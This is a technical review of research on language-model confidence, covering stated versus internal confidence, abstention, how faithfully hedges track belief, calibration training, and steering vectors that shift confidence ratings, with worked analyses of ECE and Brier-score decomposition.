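The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and on two other datasets, and it largely held in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In Magistral, erasing the estimate on the line break had little effect because the reasoning text also held that information. *DualStake* (2026) reports a similar carry-over in research agents, which rate their evidence after each search and their answer at the end. Patching in the average activation from correctly answered questions generally moved the final rating more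 than patching in an activation from a random question. The effect was weaker and less consistent in a model without chat training.

### Likely to be right, or ready to commit?

The stored estimate is more than a summary of token probabilities. In Gemma 3, six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activation on the line break at layer 40 explained 38%. Yet the ratings were slightly worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.75, respectively). The other information in the estimate doesn't seem to make the rating more accurate.

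Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* suggests that a model's stated confidence also reflects its readiness to stand by its answer. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question and, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence. In the second stage, which the earlier prompts don't mention, the model sees its answer again and decides whether to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and reply "I don't know". Kumaran also recorded the probability the model gave to the option it chose, using separate questions to rescale this probability so that it matched accuracy as closely as possible.

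For each of these signals, the decision-truth gap compares how well it predicts the later decision with how well it predicts whether the answer was right:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) each answered two sets of questions, which gives eight gaps per signal. For one pairing of model and question set, over 98% of the numerical ratings were 100, so Kumaran left that pairing out of the median and the count.

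| Signal | Range of gaps | Median | Gaps above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labels | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Calibrated token probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |

A positive gap alone does not show that stated confidence contains anything besides evidence about the truth, because a noisy estimate of correctness can also produce one. Suppose a model commits to an answer whenever its rating is above 50 and abstains otherwise. The rating then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If its AUROC for correctness is 0.65, the gap is 0.35.

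Kumaran addressed this by subtracting from each rating the part that token probability predicts:

$$r = \text{stated} - (a + b \cdot \text{token-based})$$

If the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder *r* should be noise and predict neither correctness nor abstention. With the ten labels, *r* predicted abstention in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). The reverse subtraction left a token-based remainder that predicted both, with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

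The argument assumes that token probability captures most of the evidence about truth that stated confidence contains. If it missed much of that evidence, the part of stated confidence that token probability does not account for should also have predicted correctness, and it did not. This check is weaker for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long text and barely shows in the probability of one answer token. The gap still appears in these models, where it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16.

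Kumaran then tested whether Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before any prompt had offered the chance to abstain, could predict whether it would later do so. A probe for the decision to abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. On the last token of the question, before the model had answered, the two scored 0.68 and 0.53. The decision probe's outputs also fell into two clusters, the smaller of which held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. This suggests that whether the model would abstain was largely settled as soon as it had answered.

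The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Ying and colleagues showed that a cosine near zero is weak evidence that two directions are unrelated, so the difference in accuracy is more convincing evidence.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran took the steering vectors for stated confidence and token probability and removed their overlap:

$$v_{\perp} = v_{\text{stated}} - \frac{v_{\text{stated}} \cdot v_{\text{token}}}{v_{\text{token}} \cdot v_{\text{token}}}\; v_{\text{token}}$$

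Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this remainder made it abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering along the part of the token-probability vector not shared with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

So something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision, at least in Gemma 4. Kumaran did not run the test on Gemma 3, where the two vectors were too similar (a cosine of about 0.80) for the remainder to mean much. The caution about near-zero cosines also applies here, so the separation in Gemma 4 may be less complete than the formula implies.

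### Steering a model into answering

A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models the option to abstain alongside four possible answers. Stated confidence and token probability correlated only moderately (about 0.3 to 0.4), and each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. In Gemma 3, a probe on the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability. When that token's activation was known, neither measure added much to predictions of the other. The researchers conclude that both are partial readouts of one richer internal state.

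In the earlier experiments, steering at this kind of token failed to change ratings. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a model given four options can compare them before it answers, while an open question provides none to compare. But a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use at that point, so this activation could predict ratings even if the model forms them later. The evidence for a common source is therefore stronger than the evidence that the source is at this token.

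Without steering at that position, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. From the first extreme to the second, accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. As a share of all questions, right answers therefore rose from about 20% to 50%, and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. Steering towards high confidence made the model answer many more questions without making it any better at selecting which ones to answer.

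The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks, because their measure of confidence is almost the same quantity as the outcome it is supposed to explain. They measure confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and the model abstains when abstaining is the most probable option. They also built the steering vector by contrasting trials where this difference was large with trials where it was small, so the vector may encode willingness to answer as much as confidence.

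A model's stated confidence can also change without steering. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to token-based confidence. Asking a model to report its internal probabilities doesn't reliably make it do so.

### How closely do hedges follow internal confidence?

Most replies contain no rating, and readers judge the model's confidence from its wording. Faithfulness compares this wording with internal confidence, but a plain average over many replies can mislead. A model that is sure of nearly everything will score well if it never hedges. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by sorting replies into *B* bins by internal confidence, averaging faithfulness within each bin, and giving every bin equal weight:

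$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \overline{F}_b$$

A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5 because it is perfectly faithful in the highest bin and completely unfaithful in the lowest. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence. In 2026 they reported scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

That reference point holds for wording that is always either fully decisive or not decisive at all. If every reply has the same decisiveness *d*, then with many narrow bins the score is

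$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

This gives 0.5 when *d* is 1 but 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. A model that hedged every claim to the same moderate degree would therefore outscore most current models, even though readers couldn't use its hedges to identify the claims with low internal confidence. A steering vector that adds the same amount of hedging to every claim could raise cMFG in the same way, so a steering study should also report how strongly decisiveness correlates with internal confidence.

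Results for reasoning models show why. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each step of a model's written reasoning against three estimates of internal confidence. The first uses token probabilities alone, and the second combines them with hidden states (activations in the final layer). The third has the model continue from the same point ten times and counts how many continuations agree with the original step. Their variant of cMFG covers only the range of confidence a model shows, so the scores below aren't comparable with the scores of 0.5 to 0.7 above.

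| Model | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Repeated continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored a respectable 0.74 and 0.77 on two hard question sets by the token-probability estimate. The correlations vary far more. Averaged over models and tasks, the rank correlation between a trace's decisiveness and its internal confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with repeated continuations, so the same text can look fairly faithful to internal confidence or almost unrelated to it, depending on the estimate.

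Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, estimated from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Its score dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model expressed hesitation much more often although its estimated confidence had not fallen, so its wording understated its confidence. Prompting for faithful wording, which helps ordinary models, barely changed the scores of reasoning models.

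All these scores rely on a judge that reads hedges roughly as people do. A model's hedges could still carry information if it used words like "perhaps" in its own consistent way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. Within a dataset, these averages were close together. Their standard deviation was typically 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1.

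Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan left that option out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. Whether a model hedges is a much better guide to what it would say if asked again than which hedge it uses.

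### What calibration training changes

A model can state poorly calibrated confidence even when it has a good internal estimate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on a model that forecasts events and recovered a well-calibrated signal that the model's stated probabilities distort. The signal was present from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The paper calls overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", and leaves open whether training a model to report better would improve the internal signal or degrade it.

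Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked inside a model before and after such training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For a stated confidence *p*, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 2p - p^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

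If a model states confidence *p* in an answer that has probability *q* of being correct, its expected reward is 2*qp* − *p*². This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state the true chance of being right. The formula doesn't include the model's internal confidence, which matters only as far as it helps to predict correctness.

After training, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a further evaluation on five question sets, the share of wrong answers that had a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Guo and colleagues also report that the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers widened, so the model didn't simply learn to give lower numbers.

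Training seemed to change little inside the model. When the researchers compared the trained model's predictions with the original's token by token, they differed mainly at the confidence digit, and the reasoning before it was largely unaffected. The researchers also compared the activations at that digit using centered kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same shape, and it stayed close to 1 at every layer. Before training, the late layers pushed the digit high for both right and wrong answers, but afterwards they pushed it low for many of the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had and improved how that signal is translated into a number.

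If that is right, this kind of training can make a model both better calibrated and more honest, because the number it states depends more closely on its internal confidence. But the evidence is indirect. Centered kernel alignment gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a change in a confidence direction along which they vary little. A more direct test would fit a confidence probe before training and apply it unchanged to the trained model.

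The effect also depends on what the model learns to say. Guo and colleagues trained another version to insert a marker for uncertainty partway through its reasoning. That version's late layers diverged steadily from the original model's, and its predictions changed near the marker as well as at the marker itself. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Training seems to have created a new internal state rather than improving the readout of an existing one.

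### What steering moves

Training can teach a model to translate each internal estimate into a suitable number. Steering with a fixed vector shifts the model's activations in the same way whatever the estimate is, and the effect depends on where the vector is added.

Suppose someone steers only at the final colon, where the model is about to write its rating. The answer and the line break come before the colon, so steering can't change the answer's token probabilities or the activation on the line break. It also can't change the results of repeated sampling, as long as the model answers without steering. If the rating rises from 50 to 90, only the reported confidence has changed, and a probe on the line break can show this by giving the same reading with and without the steering vector.

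Steering on the line break changes the stored estimate, and will probably also change what a probe reads at the same position in a later layer. In Kumaran's results, this estimate is a better guide to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. Lu's and Tran's probes tracked something similar, and Yang and Jia changed which answers a model took back by steering on the last token of an answer. A model steered on the line break may therefore give a higher rating and also defend its answer more readily. Its stated confidence would then match its behaviour but still differ from what repeated sampling shows.

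Nobody has yet confirmed that confidence ratings and abstention move together. The experiments that steered on the line break measured ratings, while the two abstention studies steered at the point of decision and measured abstention. Miao and Ungar's ratings are a separate case, because their model had no answer to evaluate. Vectors that add hedges to ordinary sentences, like the one Ji and colleagues use, may work through a different mechanism.

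Steering in these experiments is best described as changing the model's readiness to commit to an answer, or its report of that readiness. It did not give the model better evidence about its answers in any of them. A method that adds its vector at every token could change both the readiness and the report, along with the answer.

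## Shifting every confidence statement by the same amount

The simplest way to steer an overconfident model is to subtract the same vector from its activations on every question. If the model states 95% confidence in every answer and is right on 58% of them, subtracting the vector at the right strength lowers its stated confidence to 58% and its calibration error to zero. But the vector carries no information about which answers are wrong. Any difference between the model's confidence in right and wrong answers still has to come from the model itself, and some calibration scores don't measure that difference.

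### Two scores for calibration

To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort *N* answers into *B* groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width. They take the gap between accuracy and average stated confidence in each group and weight it by the number of answers in the group, $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

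A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence therefore has an ECE of zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, explains that this can happen because ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It averages $(p - y)^2$, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also splits into three parts, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in a few lines. In a group *k* where the model states $p_k$ and is right at a rate of $q_k$, the average squared error is

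$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)\,p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

With $w_k$ the share of answers in group *k* and $\bar{y}$ the overall accuracy, the average of $q_k(1-q_k)$ over the groups equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the variance of the $q_k$. So

$$\text{Brier} = C - R + V$$

$$C = \sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2, \qquad R = \sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2, \qquad V = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Here *C* is the calibration error, *R* is the resolution and *V* is the base-rate variance.

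The calibration error uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them. Resolution, which lowers the score, is large when some ratings go with mostly right answers and others with mostly wrong ones. The split is exact when all the ratings in a group are equal, and a close approximation otherwise.

Base-rate variance depends only on how many answers are right. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out that it is the same for any set of ratings of the same answers. So if steering changes the ratings but not the answers, a fall in ECE and a rise in the Brier score together almost always mean lost resolution. Base-rate variance is also the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses it as a benchmark that a forecast must score below to be useful.

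Signals with the same ECE can differ widely in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, an internal signal and a behavioral measure of consensus. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but behavioral consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The three figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

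### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its internal confidence is 0.9 for 60 of the answers and 0.1 for the other 40, and it is right at exactly those rates, so 54 + 4 = 58 answers are correct. The base-rate variance is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. The table compares three ways of stating confidence. The last column is the average absolute gap between the model's stated and internal confidence.

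| Stated confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Gap from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.37 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.370 |
| 58% every time (steered) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.384 |
| 90% or 10%, as believed | 0 | 0.154 | 0.09 | 0 |

Steering stated confidence from 95% to 58% eliminates the calibration error and cuts the Brier score by more than a third, but it slightly increases the average gap between stated confidence and the model's belief. Before steering, 60 statements were within 0.05 of the model's belief and 40 were 0.85 too high. Afterwards, no statement is close to the model's belief, with the 60 now 0.32 too low and the 40 still 0.48 too high.

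The small rise in the gap matters little, because it depends on taking absolute values. The average *squared* gap falls from 0.29 to 0.15, since squaring gives most weight to the 40 worst overstatements. By either measure, the steered model's gap is far from the third row's, yet ECE can't distinguish the second row from the third.

Training can also produce ratings that match accuracy on average without separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward from Damani and colleagues, $y - (p - y)^2$, which is based on the Brier score. The Brier score rewards honest reports, but training with it was not enough to produce them. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model rated fewer than 5% of its responses below 0.5, and reinforcement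 learning can only reinforce ratings that the model produces. The model mostly shifted between a few ratings it already used often until the average was about right. Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

### Finding the components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested uniform steering on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, using two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. The model answers a question, then gives its confidence in that answer when prompted a second time.

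Zhao and colleagues wanted to find out what raises the rating, but the printed number doesn't change smoothly, so they used logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before it picks one. The target-set logit difference (TSLD) compares the logits of high ratings such as 70, 85 and 99 with those of low ratings such as 0, 15 and 30, at the last token of the second prompt. A higher TSLD means that the model leans more towards a high rating. The exact choice of numbers mattered little, since at least nine of the ten most important components stayed the same with four other pairs of sets.

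They then built pairs of prompts from questions the model had got wrong, one containing the model's wrong answer and the other the correct answer. They kept only the pairs in which substituting the correct answer lowered TSLD by more than a set threshold, meaning the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

For each pair, they moved the activations in small steps from the substituted version to the original and added up how strongly TSLD responded to each connection in the network. This pointed to a small group of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately, in the middle and late layers. Disabling the top ten components together lowered Qwen's TSLD on PopQA by about 8.5. Their effects measured one at a time add up to about 20.3, so the components' functions overlap a good deal.

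The steering vector *v* for each component is its average output with the model's own answer minus its average output with the true answer. Steering replaces the component's output *h* with *h* − α*v*.

Zhao and colleagues compute these vectors once, from a small set of pairs, and subtract them on every question, including those the model answered correctly. They subtract them only at the last token before the rating, so the answers stay the same. For comparison, they try *mean ablation*, which replaces each component's output with its average from the substituted prompts.

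### The lowest ECE and the lowest Brier score

The table gives the results on all 14,267 PopQA questions.

| Intervention | Llama ECE | Llama Brier | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Steering, α = 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 | 0.245 | 0.193 |
| Steering, α = 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.166 | 0.148 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
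| Steering, α = 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.163 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.295 | 0.244 |

Measured by ECE, these are large gains, with a strength of 0.6 removing 96.5% of Llama's calibration error. But raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 while worsening its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers are the same at both strengths, so the base-rate variance is too, and the change in Brier score must come from the calibration and resolution terms. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy are spread fairly evenly, the calibration term fell by about 0.004, which means that resolution fell by nearly 0.02. Resolution could have avoided this drop only if a few percent of answers kept very large gaps at 0.6, because the Brier score squares the gaps.

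We need Llama's accuracy on PopQA to see how much resolution was left, and we can estimate it well from the appendix on standard calibration methods. One of these methods, temperature scaling, pulls all ratings towards 50% but can't push them past it. If a model is overconfident and usually wrong, temperature scaling works best when it brings every rating close to 50%, which leaves an ECE of 0.5 minus the accuracy. Llama's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.302, so its accuracy is about 20%. The same reasoning gives 19.6% for Qwen on NQOpen, and a separate estimate from the strongest steering in that dataset's table is about 20%.

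An accuracy of 20% gives a base-rate variance of 0.16. Llama's Brier score at a strength of 0.6 is 0.161, so its ratings are about as informative as a constant rating of 20%. At a strength of 0.5, the score of 0.146 implies a resolution of at least 0.018. Ratings would have roughly that resolution if they split the answers into two equal groups, one right 7% of the time and the other 33%. If the accuracy were really 22%, the resolution would still drop sharply, from about 0.03 at a strength of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.6.

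Stronger steering probably reduces resolution because the model has to turn its activations into one of a few round numbers. A moderate push first lowers the ratings on the questions where the model was least inclined to give a high number, so the ratings spread out. A stronger push lowers the rest too, until nearly all the answers have the same low rating.

At a steering strength of 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score are both 0.170. Both scores would equal the model's accuracy if it rated every answer 0, so the simplest explanation is that Qwen is right about 17% of the time and rates every answer 0. Taken literally, a rating of 0 means that an answer is certainly wrong, so under this explanation thousands of correct answers are rated as certainly wrong. Qwen's ECE is still 65.5% lower than without steering.

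Llama's ratings seem to stop falling near 17% instead. At a strength of 0.8 on PopQA, accuracy is 20% and the ECE is 0.031, which puts the average rating about three points lower, near 17%. On NQOpen, temperature scaling implies an accuracy of about 25.5%, and the ECE at the same strength is 0.089, which again puts the average rating near 17%. If that is right, some of Llama's near-perfect calibration on PopQA is luck, because its lowest usual rating is close to its accuracy on those questions.

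### How much signal about single answers survives

Zhao and colleagues argue that steering keeps the signal specific to each question, whereas mean ablation overwrites it. As a description of the activations, this is correct. Subtracting the same vector from two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged:

$$(h_1 - \alpha v) - (h_2 - \alpha v) = h_1 - h_2$$

They also point out that steering works where mean ablation fails. For Llama on MMLU, the best steering lowered ECE by 57%, while mean ablation lowered it by 3.1%. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, a strength of 0.6 cut the ECE on NQOpen from 0.626 to 0.109, while mean ablation left it at 0.615. Their case is also helped by a separate set of components, which the search found in cases where substituting the truth *raised* confidence. None of these was among the top ten for overconfidence, so steering leaves them alone, and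 they might still favor right answers.

At a strength of 0.5, both models' Brier scores on PopQA are below the base-rate variance (0.146 against 0.16 for Llama, 0.130 against 0.141 for Qwen), which supports this argument. At 0.6, Llama's scores are almost identical to those from mean ablation, which removes any question-specific information from the ten components. Even if the activations still differed between questions, hardly any of those differences affected the ratings. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that strong steering suppresses useful confidence signals.

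The other datasets offer less support. On MMLU, Qwen's best Brier score is 0.263 and Llama's is 0.242, while a model that said "50%" every time would get 0.25 whatever its accuracy. Llama's best score on NQOpen is 0.199, slightly worse than the base-rate variance of about 0.19. In those three cases, steering made the ratings much less overconfident without making them a useful guide to which answers are right. The results for the 7B model include only ECE, so they can't show whether its ratings became a useful guide.

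Reliability curves, which plot accuracy against stated confidence, look more encouraging. With steering, Llama's curves on PopQA and NQOpen move much closer to the diagonal, where the two are equal. But a point on a curve looks the same whether it represents ten answers or ten thousand. Suppose the answers that Llama still rated at 80% were right 80% of the time. Every 1% of all answers that fell in that group would add 0.0036 to the resolution. If the resolution at a strength of 0.6 is around 0.003, that group must contain fewer than 1% of the answers. The number of answers at each point would show whether steering had kept a useful range of ratings.

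Zhao and colleagues used substitution controls to test what the vector represents. The pairs that produced it contrast a wrong answer with a right one, so it might have captured an error signal. In one case, they replaced the correct answer, "politician", with "political leader", "priest" and "board game" in turn. They did the same kind of substitution across Qwen's PopQA pairs.

| Answer put in place of the model's own | Change in TSLD | Top ten components shared |
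|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer, other wording | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence dropped by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Only the drop for correct answers follows from how the pairs were chosen. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This gives no reason to expect that subtracting the components' output would lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

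This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows commitment more than correctness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a related bias, in which models are up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user. In Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the substituted answer still appears as the model's own, so the two effects may differ. But if the vector mainly encodes the difference between "the answer I gave" and "some other answer", a steered model rates its own answers partly as if they had been replaced with other answers.

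Last, Zhao and colleagues compared steering with methods that leave the model unchanged and convert its ratings afterwards. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to accuracy on half the questions, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA, compared with 0.020 for the best steering. It also did better than steering in the other three comparisons they report. When the ratings contain little information, the fitted curve is nearly flat and converts every rating to roughly the overall accuracy, which easily produces a tiny ECE. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a similar effect with temperature scaling, where high temperatures reduced ECE by lowering confidence on all questions alike.

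Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat these methods. They want to show that editing a few components changes the rating, and their results support this. But the best strength in their tables is the one with the lowest ECE on the test questions themselves. Choosing it that way fits one number to the model's accuracy, much as Platt scaling fits two. The difference for honesty is that Platt scaling produces a separate number that an operator can label as a correction, while the steered model states the corrected number as its own confidence.

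### What these scores leave open about honesty

Zhao and colleagues did not measure honesty. They compared the steered ratings with whether each answer was correct, not with an internal estimate of the model's confidence in that answer. Their results therefore don't show whether steering made the ratings more or less honest on average.

There is also a case that steering makes the model more honest. Zhao and colleagues traced the components that retrieve the facts and found that only three of the top ten were shared with the confidence circuit. They suggest that the confidence circuit may impose high confidence by default. If the high ratings never came from an estimate of being right, removing them removes a distortion. The effect also depends on the mix of questions. If the model in the earlier example instead gave 20 answers a 0.9 chance of being right and 80 answers a 0.1 chance, which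 is closer to PopQA, and was right at those rates, its accuracy would be 26%. Steering it from saying 95% every time to saying 26% every time would then lower the average gap between its stated confidence and its belief from 0.69 to 0.26.

The gap for the 20 answers the model is sure of grows from 0.05 to 0.64. Marsili treats this kind of understatement as less serious than overstatement, but a reader who acts on the ratings would discard the model's best answers along with its guesses.

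How much information a constant rating leaves out depends on how well the model could have distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), agreement among repeated answers from Llama-3.2-3B separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.868. Stated confidence was tested in four other Llama models, where it scored between 0.37 and 0.52 in three and 0.58 in the fourth. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) includes stated ratings from Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 0.55 to 0.58 on a scale where giving no confidence scores 0.50. The probability the model assigned to its answer being true scored 0.754. These studies used other questions and prompts, but their results suggest that the model could probably report something more specific than "about 20%".

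*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) draws on Zhao and colleagues' results, among others, to argue that confidence statements are poor because the model fails to express a confidence signal it has internally. Subtracting one vector can lower an inflated rating, but it can't connect each rating to the model's estimate for that answer. Adjusting the steering separately for each question could make that connection.

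## Steering each statement towards an internal estimate

To adjust steering strength for each question, a system needs an estimate for that question, a rule that converts the estimate into a strength, and a steering direction that changes the model's wording. Three research groups have built such systems, which get their estimates in different ways. The source of the estimate affects whether steering brings the wording closer to what the model believes or to how often it is right.

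### Adding doubt when repeated answers differ

Ji and colleagues first built a direction for stated uncertainty. They asked trivia questions, told the models to hedge when unsure, and had Llama-3.1-70B judge how uncertain each answer sounded. At each layer, the direction is the average activation for questions answered with a stated uncertainty of at least 0.9, minus the average for those at 0.05 or below, scaled to a length of 1. Adding the direction at every token made answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction built from TriviaQA questions also worked on two other question sets.

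Ji and colleagues used the same judge to choose the examples and measure the effect, so its scores might have reflected some other property of the text. To check, they used an unrelated model to build a second direction based on similarity to stock phrases like "Your guess is as good as mine". Adding this direction also raised the judge's scores.

The direction may encode refusing as much as hedging. The judge's instructions give a refusal the maximum uncertainty of 1, while their example of a heavily hedged answer ("I'm not really sure about this, but I think...") gets only 0.4, so a threshold of 0.9 selects mostly refusals.

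Later work supports the existence of such a direction but suggests that it mixes several things. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) strengthened 20 uncertainty features inside Qwen3-4B. The model sometimes weakened "can" to "could" and sometimes remarked that the question was playful or hypothetical. *U-Space* (2026) separates four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity, and steers along each.

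To set the strength for a question *x*, Ji and colleagues sample *N* = 10 answers, compute their semantic entropy *H*, and compare it with the stated uncertainty *v*:

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{H(x)}{\ln N} - v(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Dividing by ln *N* puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above the cap with the cap. If the ten answers all differ and the model states its answer flatly, the gap is 1 and the push is strong. If the model hedges an answer it always gives, the gap is negative and the strength is 0. The method can therefore add missing doubt but can't remove needless doubt. (The gap never exceeds 1, yet the caps for two of the models are 3 and 4, so the researchers presumably rescale it.)

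A separate detector, a logistic regression, selects which answers to steer. It uses the two kinds of uncertainty to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, which here means any wrong answer that isn't a refusal.

The table gives averages over three question sets. The correlation is between stated uncertainty and semantic entropy.

| Model | Correlation | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals |
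|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points, but only 3.4 points of that drop became hedged wrong answers. The other 6.7 points must have become refusals, since the share of correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%. Ji and colleagues wanted models to hedge rather than abstain, but about two thirds of the improvement for this model came from answering less often. In Qwen and the larger Llama, more than half of the drop became hedged answers.

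Ji and colleagues also replaced their direction with random vectors of the same strength. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's confident wrong answers.

| Question set | No steering | Random vector | Uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
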